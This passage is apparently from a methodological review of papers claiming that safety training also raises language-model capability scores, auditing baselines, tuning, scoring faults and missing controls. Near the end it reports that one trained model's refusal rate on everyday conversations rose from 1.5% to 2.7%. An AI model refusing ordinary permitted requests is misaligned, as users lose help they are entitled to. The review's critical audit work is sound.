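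All three methods chose from the same solutions, so the number of samples can't explain the difference. The two reward models had different training data, but a smaller experiment that equalised the data also favoured rating each step. The remaining weakness is that Lightman and colleagues argued that the method is safer without measuring its safety. A user who receives a single answer, with no selection, would also see none of the gain.

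### Ten papers that report both gains

Each of the ten papers in the table presents a safety method and reports better safety and at least one higher capability score. They aren't a random sample, and other papers would also qualify, including *SafeChain*. *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't qualify because it reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

*SAFEMATH* (Basu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity while it solves maths problems. *SaRO* (Mou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI) rewards traits such as truthfulness and caution. *ThinkSafe* and the other six papers came up earlier in this report. The table gives one reported gain from each paper and anything the paper reports about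 output length or cost alongside its capability scores.

| Paper | A reported gain, in points | Length or cost on the capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | +4.9 on maths problems with harmful themes (LlamaMath 8B) | Not reported |
| Mou and colleagues | +20.3 on HumanEval over ordinary safety training (Qwen2-7B) | Not reported, but about 2.5 times the tokens on a conversation test |
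| *ThinkSafe* | +2.7 averaged over four benchmarks (Qwen3-4B) | Not reported, but the same token limit |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | +4.7 on GPQA | Not reported in the main text |
| Kim and colleagues (InvThink) | +5 on GPQA (Qwen3-8B) | Not reported |
| Jeung and colleagues (SAFEPATH, without training) | +8.1 on GPQA (8B model) | Running time similar or lower |
| Fu and colleagues (OPSA) | +2.6 averaged over five benchmarks (Qwen3-8B) | Not reported in the main text |
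| *Mitigating Safety Tax* (DGR, light fine-tuning) | +1.4 averaged over four benchmarks | Not reported in the main text |
| Mao and colleagues | +0.4 on AIME (Qwen3-32B) | Average tokens within 1% of the original |
| *EcoAlign* | +15.4 on usefulness | 31.9 times the price of a standard response |

Only three of the ten papers report a length, time or price that readers can compare with the gain. In two of those three, the method used about as much compute as the baseline or less, so extra compute isn't an obvious explanation for the gain. In the third, the method used far more compute than the baseline.

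### A steering method with tuned strengths

Basu and colleagues built ToxicGSM, a test made of grade-school maths problems that mention crimes, weapons or abuse. They had a model without safety training rewrite GSM8K problems to include this content while keeping the numbers and the arithmetic. About 1,920 problems passed the checks, one of which was that another maths model could solve them.

Their method is a form of activation steering, which means adding fixed numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. To find a safety direction, they fed the model harmful questions with either a harmful or a safe answer and recorded its activity at the last token in every layer. The main direction in which the two sets of recordings differed became the safety vector. They made a maths vector in the same way, from correct GSM8K solutions and copies in which they had swapped the operations, such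 as addition for subtraction. At every token and layer, the steered model's activity is

h′ = h + α · (maths vector) + β · (safety vector),

rescaled to the original size of h. The settings α and β control the strength of each vector.

The table gives accuracy on ToxicGSM. The safety prompt told the model not to produce harmful content and to answer unsafe requests with a safe alternative.

| Model | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Safety vector | Both vectors |
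|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaMath 8B | 84.9% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| LlamaMath 70B | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 86.9% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 78.2% | 70.9% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.7% | 49.0% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

The paper reports a gain of 2–5% with both vectors, but the differences in its table range from 1.3 to 7.9 points. Part of that gain comes from a vector designed to improve maths, which isn't a safety method. The safety vector alone added 3.1 and 7.4 points to the two LlamaMath models and less than one point to DeepSeekMath and Qwen2-Math, while Qwen3-4B got just one more answer right. Basu and colleagues still conclude that safety alignment "universally enhances mathematical reasoning".

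Tuning probably inflated the gains somewhat. Basu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of α and β (four values of each) and reported the best one for each model, while the unsteered model had no settings to tune. They describe no separate set of tuning questions, so they seem to have chosen the settings on the same problems they used for the final scores.

As a rough estimate, if steering had no real effect and exactly one of the two versions were right on 10% of the 1,920 problems at any given setting, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.1 ÷ 1,920), or about 0.7 points. The best of 16 independent settings would then on average score 1.8 standard errors above zero, an apparent gain of about 1.3 points. The real inflation is likely to be smaller because neighbouring settings give similar results. It could account for much of DeepSeekMath's gain, but not for the 4.9 points on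 LlamaMath 8B.

Extra output is unlikely to explain the gain. Steering adds no text to the prompt. The paper doesn't measure response lengths, but it notes from examples that steered responses tend to be shorter. In one example, the unsteered model copies out the whole problem before solving it, while the steered model starts directly on the arithmetic.

The way the program read answers is harder to rule out. It looked for a number inside a box command, a common way to mark a final answer, and took the last number in the response if there was no box. A model that mentioned another number after a correct but unboxed answer would lose the point. Basu and colleagues count at most nine gibberish responses for each model, but they don't count how often the program fell back on the last number. Only DeepSeekMath's prompt asked for a box, and DeepSeekMath gained the least from the two vectors. That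 fits a format effect, though one model out of five is weak evidence.

Their explanation is that harmful words distract the model and steering reduces the distraction. They estimated how much each word in the problem influenced the answer, and found that steering increased the influence of the numbers. In problems where steering corrected a wrong answer, the harmful words also lost influence. The results on ordinary GSM8K problems, which have no harmful words, are consistent with this. With both vectors, LlamaMath 8B fell from 81.5% to 80.1% and Qwen2-Math from 80.4% to 79.6%, while DeepSeekMath rose from 32.5% to 36.3%. DeepSeekMath's GSM8K scores are so far below its 87% on ToxicGSM that the program probably missed many of its answers. If the distraction account is right, the method helps models ignore harmful words but doesn't improve their maths in general.

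The data needed for a better test mostly exist, because each ToxicGSM problem has a harmless original. A researcher could choose the vector strengths using half of the problems, then test the harmful and harmless versions of the other half with both the safety vector and unrelated vectors of the same strength. A gain that appeared only with the safety vector and only on the harmful versions would support the distraction account.

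Length may also have affected the safety results. An automatic scorer rated each step of a response for harm, and the researchers summed the ratings. If harmful steps get positive ratings, a response with fewer of them gets a lower total even when each step is equally harmful. Human ratings are better evidence. In a sample of 200 problems, human raters judged 50% of the steered LlamaMath responses safe, compared with 40.5% of the unsteered ones.

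### Baselines that score suspiciously low

LlamaMath 70B gained the most from steering, but its unsteered score was oddly low, slightly below that of the 8B model from the same family. The safety prompt raised the 70B score by as much as the safety vector did, and a rival steering method raised it to 91.3%. When several unrelated changes produce about the same gain, the baseline may have had a fault that any of them could fix, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

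*ThinkSafe* shows a similar pattern. It tested six kinds of safety training on Qwen3 models. Every arm used the same prompts and token limit, with eight answers per question. The table gives their GPQA scores.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.3% | 50.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 53.0% | 59.4% |
| SafeChain | 51.0% | 58.2% |
| STAR-1 | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| SAFEPATH | 53.5% | 61.2% |
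| SafeKey | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 53.8% | 59.7% |

All six methods raised the 8B model's score by at least seven points. They include DirectRefusal, which trains the model to refuse without thinking and is unlikely to teach it graduate-level science. The original 8B model also scored below the 4B model, and Mao and colleagues measured the same 8B model at 57.3%. Using that figure as the baseline would shrink ThinkSafe's average gain over four benchmarks from 2.3 points to about 0.7.

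The GSM8K results show signs of the same problem. The original Qwen3-8B scored 85.3% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, but Nie and colleagues measured 93.1% with its reasoning switched off and a limit of 512. The prompt in *ThinkSafe* required the response to end with a set phrase. Safety training may have made the model more likely to use that phrase, or the scoring program may have missed some of the original model's answers for another reason. Reading the original model's answers that were marked wrong would quickly show whether either explanation is right.

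Identical prompts and scoring rules therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison. The same concern applies to the low scores in Fu and colleagues' HumanEval test and InvThink's MATH500 test.

ThinkSafe's other gains are more credible but uneven. The average reasoning score rose for five of nine models and fell for the other four. The largest rises were 3.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Both models also improved, by 3.2 points each, when the researchers repeated the training with a different program to filter the examples. But most of the DeepSeek model's gain and about half of Qwen3-4B's came from the 30 problems in AIME. Qwen3-4B's AIME score rose from 67.5% to 73.3%, a difference of less than two problems.

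An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, suggests that the reasoning traces in ThinkSafe's training data matter a great deal. Removing the traces from refusals but keeping them for harmless requests lowered Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score from 77.2% to 57.8%. Both versions learned to refuse harmful requests, so the refusals alone can't explain the higher score. Output lengths on the benchmarks would show whether the model trained without traces in its refusals had also stopped reasoning on ordinary problems.

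### Reasoning in only one arm

Mou and colleagues began with models that hadn't learned to write long reasoning traces. The first stage of SaRO trained a model on 10,505 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. About three-quarters of these were general instructions, and the rest concerned safety. The second stage trained the model to prefer traces that reflect on safety early. The baseline for ordinary safety training used similar instructions, but its examples had answers without traces.

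| Version | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | Tokens per answer on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | – |
| with general fine-tuning | 66.4% | 47.8% | 44.8% | – |
| with ordinary safety training | 68.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 173 |
| with SaRO, first stage | 68.6% | 48.6% | 67.8% | 483 |
| with SaRO, both stages | 68.4% | 51.8% | 67.8% | 428 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.2% | 11.6% | 31.7% | – |
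| with general fine-tuning | 57.5% | 14.4% | 40.7% | – |
| with ordinary safety training | 58.1% | 12.8% | 41.5% | 135 |
| with SaRO, first stage | 58.6% | 15.6% | 43.8% | 431 |
| with SaRO, both stages | 59.2% | 15.4% | 42.8% | 422 |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. SaRO scored 24 points higher on MATH than the original Qwen2-7B, but general fine-tuning without safety examples had already added 20. Compared with ordinary safety training, SaRO gained 1.8 points for Qwen2-7B and 2.6 for Llama 3. The test used 500 problems, so both of these gains are within the margin of error calculated in the earlier worked example.

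The 20-point gain on HumanEval is far too large to be chance. Mou and colleagues asked the baselines to reason step by step on MATH but to answer directly on MMLU and HumanEval. The SaRO models had learned to reason before answering anything, so on HumanEval only they wrote out their reasoning. That could explain why Qwen2-7B gained so much more on programming than on maths, but not why Llama 3 gained only 1.3 points on HumanEval.

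The whole HumanEval gain for Qwen2-7B appeared after the first stage, when the model learned from GPT-4o's reasoning on thousands of general instructions. Training another copy on those general examples alone would show whether the safety examples contributed to the gain. Asking the safety-trained baseline to reason before it writes code, or giving it two or three attempts and a way to choose among them, would test how much of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

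One result suggests that longer responses aren't automatically better here. Mou and colleagues also trained on the shortest of five sampled traces for each question. This cut responses on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, by about 45%, to 232 tokens for Llama 3 and 235 for Qwen2-7B. MT-Bench scores rose slightly, from 5.33 to 5.41 for Llama 3 and from 5.74 to 6.08 for Qwen2-7B. These models still wrote 35–70% more than the ordinary baseline. The paper doesn't give their scores on MATH or HumanEval, so longer responses may still help on those tests.

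### Equal training compute

Jagadeesh and colleagues use "compute-matched" to refer to training compute, meaning that their baseline and the model they compared it with received the same amount of reinforcement learning. The baseline trained entirely on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. The other model spent 5% of its mixture on realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for fifteen beneficial traits. It did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and also scored higher on capability tests.

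| Benchmark | Baseline | With beneficial traits | Difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

This is the best-documented gain of the four, because the baseline received the same amount of training and the paper reports an interval for every difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues present the results mainly as evidence that the training did no damage.

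The GPQA interval has a margin of 2.5 points. With one answer per question, the margin would again be about six points, so the researchers probably sampled several answers to each question. If they treated repeated answers as separate questions, the interval is too narrow. The intervals also compare one trained model with another, and a second training run might give a different gap.

Models trained with equal compute can still use different amounts at inference. Rewards for careful planning and for being open about uncertainty could train a model to think for longer about everything, and the main text gives no response lengths. On SWE-Bench Pro, working longer seems unlikely to explain the gain if the token limits were generous, since the UK AI Security Institute found that doubling an already large budget added only about 0.3 points. Length could matter much more under a tight limit. For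 GPQA, a plot of accuracy against tokens for both models would show whether longer responses explain the gain.

The researchers already have a model that could help separate the other explanations. They trained it on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. It did not improve significantly over the baseline on ten alignment and health tests, which is good evidence that the rewards mattered for those results. The main text doesn't report its scores on GPQA or SWE-Bench Pro. If they matched the beneficial-trait model's scores, the capability gain would have come from the conversations rather than the traits.

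Refusals need a separate check because none of the four capability scores would reflect them. On everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

### Which controls are missing

The next table shows which of five controls each of these four papers used. "Not controlled" means the paper describes a comparison without the control. "Not reported" means the paper doesn't give enough information to tell. The entries for Jagadeesh and colleagues refer to their main text.

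| Control on the capability tests | Basu and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | *ThinkSafe* | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Equal inference compute | Not controlled | Not controlled | Equal limit only | Not reported |
| Same prompt format and scoring | Yes | Not controlled | Yes | Not reported |
| Equal tuning of both arms | Not controlled | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
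| Uncertainty of the gain | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

No paper provides more than two of the five, and none reports the length of its models' responses on the tests where they improved. Those lengths would have been the easiest of the five to provide, since the researchers had to generate every response to score it.

The likely explanations differ from paper to paper. For SaRO, the main concern is that only one arm used reasoning. For ThinkSafe's result with Qwen3-8B, it is a faulty baseline. In SafeMath, the maths vector and the tuning account for part of the gain, and extra output probably accounts for none. Correcting all four results for token count alone would miss most of what may be wrong with them.

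A claim that lacks this control is unproven but may still be true. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about its own audit, and starts to test whether the claims hold up by examining improvements on a benchmark whose noise it had measured. In the multi-agent studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, more than half of the gains over a single answer held up against repeated sampling. Nobody has run enough of these re-tests on safety methods to know whether their gains would hold up more or less often.
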